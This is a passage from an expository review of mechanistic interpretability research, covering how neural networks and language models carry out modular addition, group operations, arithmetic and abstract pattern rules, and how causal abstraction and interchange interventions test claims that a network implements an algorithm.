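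Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention settings between constant and standard, and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, though some networks may have mixed the two. But these comparisons left out networks whose number codes did not form clean circles, and those may use mechanisms that nobody has worked out. Under the researchers' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer networks had circular codes, and no more than 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, but the researchers left detailed study of these for later.

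### Inside the middle layer

Nanda and colleagues had described the middle layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer converts one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked the Pizza algorithm's doubling step by running every input, which is close to writing out a table of results. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer's units perform this conversion in a network with constant attention.

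Each unit has its own angle, φ. Ignoring the length of the midpoint, its activity is the positive part of cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), and its effect on the logit for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). With a unit for every angle, the total effect would be the integral of the product of these two expressions over a full turn, which is exactly (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c)). The real network has a limited number of units, with angles spread fairly evenly around the circle. Their sum approximates the integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

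The approximation was within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact integral. Yip and colleagues also used their explanation to calculate an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. That limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but still informative. The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 78 of the 151 networks they trained, every unit had the same main frequency in its inputs and outputs, and the output angles were very close to double the input angles.

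"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports a problem for tests based on graded outputs. Its main network had constant attention and a middle layer that worked like a Pizza, yet the Clock formula fitted the network's logits better, explaining 98 per cent of the variation against 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. The cause was a second, weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term to the logits proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), which supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza is weak.

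The weaker wave can make a Pizza look like a Clock on some input pairs. If it is a third as strong as the main wave, the right answer scores 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 for 10 + 10 and 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 for 0 + 20. A tester who compared these two pairs would conclude that the network was a Clock. Yip and colleagues could see the Pizza because they split each unit's response into two parts and found that one part matched the Pizza formula almost perfectly, which requires access to the activations. A tester who knew of the weaker wave could still look for its traces in other pairs, such as 25 + 54, where the same calculation gives 0.36.

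### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

For example, 50 + 51 is 101, which is 10 modulo 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can also find this answer from remainders alone. The inputs leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so the answer must leave 3. They leave 11 and 12 when divided by 13, and these add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists below 91, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is always exactly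 one such number.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of the lists. A circle with frequency k puts certain numbers close together, and a unit responds to a group of neighbours on its circle. We can see how this would work with the three main frequencies of the Pizza network. These are the five numbers closest to 20 on each circle, including 20 itself:

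| Frequency | Closest numbers to 20 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 6, 13, 20, 27, 34 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 20, 39, 40 |
| 44 | 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 |

The number 20 is the only one in all three groups. The network adds up scores instead of comparing lists, so its version is graded. Under the Clock formula, 13 scores 0.99 on the circle with frequency 17, but its total over all three circles is only 0.56, while the total for 20 is 3.

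McCracken and colleagues proved a theorem implying that a few randomly chosen frequencies are enough. For a modulus of 59, five give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer scores more than 0.5 higher than any other. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine, whereas a table of answers would need 10,000 times as many entries. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers could also replace the units' activity with simple waves without losing accuracy, across a wide range of designs with one to four layers. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact groups.

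### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures and still call the same algorithm. In an appendix, they place the approximate theorem at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because a lookup table computes the same function without using the theorem.

The theorem fits better at Peacocke's level 1.5, since the Clock and the Pizza draw on the same information, the positions of the inputs on a few circles. They still differ at the algorithmic level. After step 2, the Clock is in the same state for 10 + 10 as for 0 + 20, because it keeps only the sum of the angles. The Pizza is in two different states, because the midpoints are at different distances from the centre. The two methods can't be strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, since their intermediate states don't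 correspond one to one. The methods can therefore share a template, as McCracken and colleagues claim, and still be different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues claim.

Whether a network uses a rule or heuristics also depends on how closely we look. A single unit that responds to one group of neighbours resembles a narrow cue, and combining several such groups resembles the system with 500 cues, which combined rough size with the last digit. Both find the candidate that fits every partial clue. Unlike the cues, however, the circles treat all numbers alike. If the network's code for 10 moved to another number's position on every circle, the answers to all 117 pairs containing 10 would change accordingly. This is the structure Evans asked for, with one state for each word, or here for each number. By that standard, the Clock and the Pizza are both rule-based, so a tester who only wants to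 tell rules from heuristics need not distinguish them.

Any two methods look the same under a vague enough description, so calling them one algorithm is informative only if the description rules out other methods. The description here rules out column addition and lookup tables, and it predicts how many frequencies a network will need.

### Whether real networks use the Clock

Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They accept that the Clock is possible in theory but argue that training does not produce it in practice. They examined the signals entering the middle layer of the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the standard network were a Clock, its signals for each frequency should form the edge of a circle, since only the sum of the angles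 would matter. In both networks the signals formed a filled disc, which is the pattern that midpoints make.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The units of the standard and constant-attention networks responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, and the two designs had very similar distributions. A third design, which received the two codes side by side instead of added together, kept the angles separate and formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They regard the disc as a flattened torus and conclude that all the designs use one family of representations.

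Their own results do not fully rule out the original distinction. Gradient symmetricity differed strongly on average between standard and constant-attention networks, although neither of the earlier measures always separated the two groups. They also found a few units in the standard networks that responded directly to a + b, as a Clock's would. The standard networks may therefore be mostly Pizza with some multiplication added. The weaker wave that Yip and colleagues found suggests how such a network could still have Clock-like logits.

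Later papers still use the names despite this challenge. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the network studied by Nanda and colleagues as using the Clock, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to multiplication, credits the approximate theorem with unifying the known methods of addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 for its networks, far above the cut-off of 0.6 for a Pizza. These values are good evidence about the pattern of the logits but, given the disc in the standard network, much weaker evidence about the steps that produce them.

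*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the trained network as taking a majority vote among units, each tuned to one frequency. It predicts false peaks in the logits at 2a and 2b, which a behavioural test could check: for 0 + 20, the answers 0 and 40 should score higher than other wrong answers. Such peaks arise when scores depend on a − b, because cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) is the average of cos(w(2a − c)) and cos(w(2b − c)). The pure Clock formula has no such term. All these results concern small networks trained on one task, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B first uses ordinary addition for hours and months.

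### Shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as a single one. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the equivalent single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Modular addition is another example, in which the operations are turns of a circle.

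*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed that networks solve such tasks by a general form of the Clock. The network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each candidate by a quantity called the trace, which is highest for the right answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, used an identical set-up but found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. In the paper's account, the network's units respond to sets of shuffles called cosets, such as the 24 that move the first card to third place, and the network counts how many of these sets contain both the true result and the candidate.

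The two accounts are hard to tell apart from outputs because their scores are closely related. Two shuffles share one such set for each card they send to the same place. For one of the main matrix representations, the trace equals the number of those cards minus one. The right answer agrees on all five cards, so it gets a trace of 4 and a count of 5. A candidate that agrees on two cards gets a trace of 1 and a count of 2. The two scores therefore rank all candidates in the same order.

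Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. They proposed a more detailed circuit that has both properties. To test it, they gave a program the network's weights and an explanation of them. The program had to prove a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it would take to try all 14,400 pairs.

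They tried this on 100 networks. The explanation based on cosets never guaranteed more than 0 per cent accuracy. Their own guaranteed an average of 50.4 per cent, with nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the rest. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the proposed circuit in ways the researchers could identify. A low guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the program's assumptions may have been too cautious. But the results show that an explanation can be nearly complete for one network and fail for another that differs only in its random starting weights, even though both get every pair right.

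Stander and colleagues used causal interventions to support their coset account. Wu and colleagues also repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions are only weak evidence for the account.

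## Arithmetic and abstract rules inside language models

Small networks trained only on modular addition represent numbers as points on circles. A language model uses the same weights for addition as for its other tasks, so its method could easily be messier. Researchers have examined several open models since 2024 and have reached different conclusions about some of the same models. One team found a collection of heuristics, while another found a version of the Clock, a method that adds numbers by adding angles on a circle.

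### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit that does arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They judged that a component mattered if the swap lowered the probability of 158, the correct answer, or raised that of 38, the answer to the other problem.

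Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. Few of its attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, had much effect on its answers, and six were enough for addition. The main heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, the equals sign. From about layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could recover the answer from that position. In each of these later layers, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for the calculation.

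To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit and rescaling the result. The circuit scored 0.96, which they describe as 96 per cent of the model's performance. This isn't the share of problems the circuit gets right, because a circuit could score nearly 1 even if the right answer often came a close second.

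Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a recognisable pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder (for example, when the first number is even), a digit pattern (a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the ones), or two equal numbers. Some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers.

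An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match if at least 60 per cent of the prompts that most activated a neuron fitted the heuristic's pattern. That standard is generous, because each neuron could match any of a long list of patterns, including ranges of several widths, remainders after division by 11 different numbers and many combinations of digits.

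Removing neurons gives better evidence. For each heuristic, the researchers removed all its neurons and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic with accuracy on prompts that don't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and usually fell less on the others. In a second test, they removed neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics left accuracy close to zero.

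Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training. They did not replace an earlier method, and there was no sudden change like the grokking of the small networks.

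### 36 + 59 with five cues

Suppose that five neurons are active for 36 + 59, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its cue. Here is the support they give to the right answer and two wrong ones:

| Cue | 95 | 98 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 80 and 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum is between 90 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
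| The sum is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 |

No other number gets more than 3. If we remove the neuron for sums ending in 5, the right answer still wins 4 to 3. If we also remove the neuron for odd sums, 95 ties with 92 and 98. This kind of overlap helps explain why the real model lost only part of its accuracy when one heuristic was removed.

All five cues describe the sum, though, and a neuron can respond to "the sum ends in 5" only if something has already combined the last digits. The label doesn't explain how the network combined them. Labels for neurons in real models have the same gap. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applied the classification to addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, and about 79 per cent of the labels described the sum, while the rest described the numbers being added. A neuron can easily compute the sum's rough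 size because it already adds weighted signals. The last digit is harder because 6 + 9 and 2 + 3 have to produce the same response.

### Numbers on a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, suggested how a model might do this. They found that addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic depended on repeating, wave-like patterns in the model's internal representations of numbers. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers depends only on the last digit, one that repeats every two separates odd from even, and one that repeats every hundred gives the rough size of a number below 100. As in the Clock, each period corresponds to a circle of numbers.

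The number 36 is six tenths of a turn from the start of the circle with period 10, and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the turns for 36 and 59 add up to 0.95 of a turn, and on the circle with period 2 they end at the position of the odd numbers. These are almost the same facts as four of the five cues, and only the remainder after division by 3 has no counterpart.

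Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers using components with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus one that grows linearly with the number. They call this representation a helix because a circle stretched along a line makes a spiral. It takes nine values to describe, two for each of the four circles and one for the line.

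To test whether GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers when it adds, researchers gave it sums with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with ones calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for the best nine values from a standard statistical summary. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

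In GPT-J, the activations at the equals sign also came to fit a helix for the sum. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 seem to turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. Their evidence is weaker for the middle of this process than for its start and end, because they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the sum. The Pizza algorithm, or a small table of digit sums, could also produce a helix for the sum. That helix also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

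### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows more clearly how a model combines the numbers, using questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve, where it could find the answer by going halfway round.

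The researchers showed this with interchange interventions, in which they copied activations from one prompt to another along a few directions that carry the result. When they copied these activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. When they copied them from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The predicted number appeared in over 60 per cent of these trials. Questions with totals of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but they produced different numbers, a difference that calculating modulo 12 would have erased.

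The model's mistakes also fit this account. For offsets of up to one full cycle, most errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. A model that adds first needs an extra step when the total exceeds 12, whereas moving around a circle is no harder from December than from June. Even when the model gave the wrong month, the interventions recovered the correct total 63 per cent of the time.

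Much of the addition takes place in layer 18, where the model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Removing them, 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons, cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on a circle with that group's period. Two of the neurons track whether the answer is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the correct answer to the answers immediately before and after it.

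Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals. For questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one signal that depended on the starting point and another that depended on the number of steps. The Clock needs products of this kind. For ordinary sums, both signals depended on both numbers, so the exact steps are less clear. The researchers also had to push the activations ten times harder than normal to steer answers along the circles, so the later layers may use more than the circles.

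The periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Deqing Fu and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers in different bases. In base 10, the model encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the model did no better than guessing on this test, and its waves had arbitrary periods. The researchers explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor above 1, and 16 doesn't. This explanation seems incomplete, because the last digit shows whether a number is odd in base 16 as well as in base 10.

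### Symbols, word problems and code

A model can solve a sum in symbols and fail a word problem that requires the same sum. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether models use different neurons for the two formats. In Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, it identified important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, then selected the neurons that were important for all three. For addition and subtraction, these shared neurons were enough to preserve nearly all the performance of the later layers.

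The researchers then took problems the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that a failure means the circuit was in the wrong state.

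The repairs are weaker evidence for shared steps across formats than the figures suggest. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could read the answer by layer 19, and the copied activity came from layer 16 and every layer above it. The intervention may therefore have given the model the answer. That would show that the model stores answers from different formats in a common code, but it might still reach those answers by different steps.

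The heuristics were less stable across the three formats than the neurons were. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31 per cent, although partial agreement was well above chance. A label such as "range neuron" therefore roughly describes what a neuron does in one setting.

Findings also depend on the length of the numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe recovered the whole answer up to 73 per cent of the time when answers were below 1,000. Barman and colleagues could hardly recover even the last digit of the sum from their version of the same model, but they used numbers of up to 15 digits, which the model receives as several tokens.

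### One mechanism at two scales

| Study | Models | Account of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Many separate heuristics |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | The Clock, on a helix |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Llama-3.1-8B | Circles with six periods, also used for months, days and hours |
| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | Heuristic neurons shared by three formats |

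GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in each of the first two rows, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Much of it probably comes from how the mechanisms are described. A neuron whose activity follows a wave with period 10, peaking at sums ending in 5, would be classified as a digit-pattern neuron, while one that follows a slow wave would be classified as a range neuron. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for rough size and one for the last digit, would also fit either description.

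Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified may act after the arithmetic is done. They took neurons from the whole second half of Llama3-8B, while the addition in Llama-3.1-8B takes place largely in layer 18. Their neuron for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it may help turn an already computed result into a token and have little to do with the arithmetic. A collection of narrow detectors in later layers is compatible with a general procedure in earlier ones.

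Some of the conflict remains. Nikankin and colleagues think the waves are only part of a more complex mechanism, and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't account for remainders after division by 3 or 7. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with wave formulas, the model kept only about 75 per cent of its performance. Heuristics that don't involve waves could account for the missing quarter.

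Newer models may also work differently. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified 22 directions in Gemma4-12B that control its answer to a sum. The 11 most wave-like directions accounted for only 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B. The measurement comes from layer 43 of 48, so it concerns how Gemma stores a result more than how it adds.

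They also compared sums in text with the same sums in pictures. Directions learned from one format had only about half their usual effect in the other, but rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91 per cent. The two formats therefore have different codes for the same arrangement of numbers, the sort of difference Anderson thought behaviour could not reveal.

### Patterns such as ABA

Numbers recur so often in text that a model can learn shortcuts for particular ones, but patterns of arbitrary words leave less room for that. After "dog cup dog" and "lamp tree lamp", which follow the pattern ABA, "rain shoe" should be completed with "rain". After "cup dog dog" and "tree lamp lamp", which follow ABB, it should be completed with "shoe". Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

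Llama3-70B gets 95 per cent of such problems right with randomly chosen words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model solves them in three stages, each using a different set of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark each word's role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word with that role and output it.

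Their main intervention separates a word's role from the word itself. For example, one prompt begins "dog cup dog" and ends "rain shoe", while another begins "cup dog dog" and ends "shoe rain". The correct answer to both is "rain", but the final "dog" has role A in the first example and role B in the second. Copying a state from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if the state represents only the word or the answer, but should shift the model towards "shoe" if it represents the role.

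It did shift, and the effect appeared where the account predicts, at the last word of each example in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. Removing the heads for any one stage quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, while the researchers could remove nearly all the lowest-scoring heads before that happened. The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the heads in the first two stages still carried traces of the particular words. This might help explain why a model's reasoning can depend on content that should be irrelevant.

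Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the three-stage account on small transformers they trained from scratch. They again found heads that mark roles, but not the other two stages. Instead, the networks stored the last two words in separate directions of their activations and rotated these by an amount that depended on the rule, so that the output layer read the right word. Networks can therefore apply the same abstract rule by different algorithms.

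Li and Webb also measured how far a network's answers depend on an abstract role. They averaged the activations over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, added the difference to the activations for a new prompt, and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule gives. In one experiment, they varied the share of words that always had the same role in training from none to all. Every network scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test problems, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero as the share rose. When every word had a fixed role, a network could succeed by learning which words go with which role.

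A transfer test can expose this shortcut. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if every word had had a fixed role in training. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed even with fixed roles. Ordinary accuracy was also uninformative for a network with 100 words and no fixed roles. Its flip rate was only 5 per cent when it first became accurate on ordinary problems, and rose sharply with much more training.

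A simple network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that some state for the role causes the answer, but it provides little evidence about the steps in between.

### Heuristics that never fail

Whether heuristics that are right on every input amount to a rule depends partly on how many inputs there are. A fixed list of ranges cannot cover numbers of every length, so the system would have to reuse its cues at each column and keep track of the carries, which is already one procedure with variables. For numbers from 0 to 99, the 500 cues, if always right, would differ from column addition only in what causes the answers.

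Evans's criterion requires a single internal state behind all the answers that involve the same item. Language models meet it too easily if the items are the numbers. A model processes 36 before it reaches 59, so its state at that point is the same in every sum that begins with 36. This would be true even if the later layers looked up the answer in a table of 10,000 sums. The criterion is informative only about the step that combines the two numbers, a step that Evans's 20 states did not include.

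For that step, the evidence from Llama-3.1-8B favours a rule of limited scope. The same 28 neurons contribute to sums, months, weekdays and hours, and there are too few of them for each pair of last digits to have its own. All digits are also handled alike on a circle, so the procedure that takes 6 and 9 to 5 also takes 7 and 9 to 6. Removing the two neurons for odd and even caused systematic errors, as we would expect from damage to a shared procedure. But the circles found so far go up to 100, and the tests used numbers that fit into a single token, so these results don't show that the model has a method for sums of any length.

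In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer a different standard, by which a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They expect such circuits to exist alongside heuristics in the same model, which fits the mixed findings on arithmetic. But compactness doesn't rule out heuristics, as the 500 cues show.

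The small networks with high flip rates meet the causal criterion more clearly than any of the models that do addition. A single change, calculated from one set of prompts, switches the rule for new prompts that use different words. Such a switch would be unexpected in a network that stored a separate response for each combination of words.

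## Testing the claim that a network implements an algorithm

Li and Webb switched a network from one rule to another, but this does not show the intermediate steps of the network's computation. Testing a claim about those steps requires checking each intermediate variable of the proposed algorithm. The usual standard is causal abstraction, in which interventions on the network have the same effects as corresponding interventions on a simpler algorithm.

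### Swapping one state

An algorithm can add three numbers, a, b and c, by computing the intermediate variable a + b and then adding c. For 2, 3 and 4, a + b is 5 and the output is 9. For 6, 8 and 1, a + b is 14 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the first input, the base, but replace a + b with its value from the second input, the source. The algorithm then adds 14 to the base's last number, 4, and outputs 18.

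A network that implements this algorithm should also give 18. To check, we run the network on the base, replace the activations that supposedly hold a + b with those from the source, and let the later layers finish. Other outputs would suggest that the activations hold something else:

| What the swapped activations hold | Output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| b + c | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| a alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
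| b alone | 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 |
| The finished answer | 15 |
| Nothing the later layers use | 9 |

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The score needs a baseline, because guessing would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no task.

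A causal abstraction is exact only if the match holds for every variable in the algorithm and every combination of swaps. Changing the network's state and then translating it into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm's variable.

### Choosing what to swap

A network's activations have no labels, so the researcher also needs an alignment map, a function that assigns internal states to variables. The map can't always match a variable to a single unit. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a + b − c and 2c, and the next layer adds them. The base input gives 1 + 8 = 9, and the source input gives 13 + 2 = 15. If we replace only the first unit's base activation with its source activation, the output is 13 + 8 = 21, which matches no row of the table.

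However, the layer holds a + b as the first activation plus half the second. We use an alignment map that calculates this sum and takes c as half the second activation. It gives a + b = 5 and c = 4 for the base, and a + b = 14 and c = 1 for the source. We replace the 5 with 14 and run the map backwards, which sets the units to 10 and 8. The output is now 18, as the algorithm predicts.

An alignment map has to be reversible so that the researcher can return the altered state to the network. The one above is also linear, since it only multiplies activations by constants and adds them up. In practice, researchers use distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map step by step until swaps produce as many of the predicted outputs as possible. They then measure the map's accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs.

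Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an application to a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to distinguish cases where both pairs match or both differ from cases where only one pair matches. The proposed algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the results. An earlier study by Geiger and other colleagues could not find the results of the pair comparisons in separate sets of units, but a rotation, a linear map that turns the axes without stretching them, was enough to reveal them.

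### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A successful swap supports a proposed algorithm only to the extent that other algorithms would have failed the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many algorithms would pass. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

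They searched in two ways. In one, they began with the circuit, removing units and links in every possible combination and keeping each remainder that still computed XOR by itself. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of its units. In the other, they began with the algorithm and looked for groups of units whose states they could swap with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both searches found explanations that were not unique:

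| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour? | No, 85 circuits do so perfectly |
| Does each circuit have only one interpretation? | No, each has 535.8 on average |
| Does only one algorithm align with the network? | No, both of the two they tried align perfectly |
| Does an algorithm align with only one part of the network? | No, they found 159 perfect mappings for the two algorithms |

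A circuit can have several interpretations, even at the level of a single unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both interpretations fit its activity perfectly, but they lead to different accounts of how the later units produce XOR.

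Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various logic gates, varying the number of units in each hidden layer. As that number rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

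Logic gates are an unusually hard case for identifying an algorithm. Two true-or-false inputs allow only four combinations, and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Adding three single digits allows 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which provide many more tests that could rule out a wrong algorithm. A rule for XOR also differs little from a lookup table, since the complete table has only four entries. The study therefore shows that perfect scores don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show that a rule and a set of heuristics would usually both pass on a larger task.

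Three studies of language models found the same kind of ambiguity but disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different inputs for the same task led to different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that these circuits were functionally interchangeable. If so, it matters little which one an analysis finds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

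### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as with all finite texts.
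2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The researchers argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. For example, they prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, provided that activations are exact real numbers. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the assumption is an idealisation for networks in practice.

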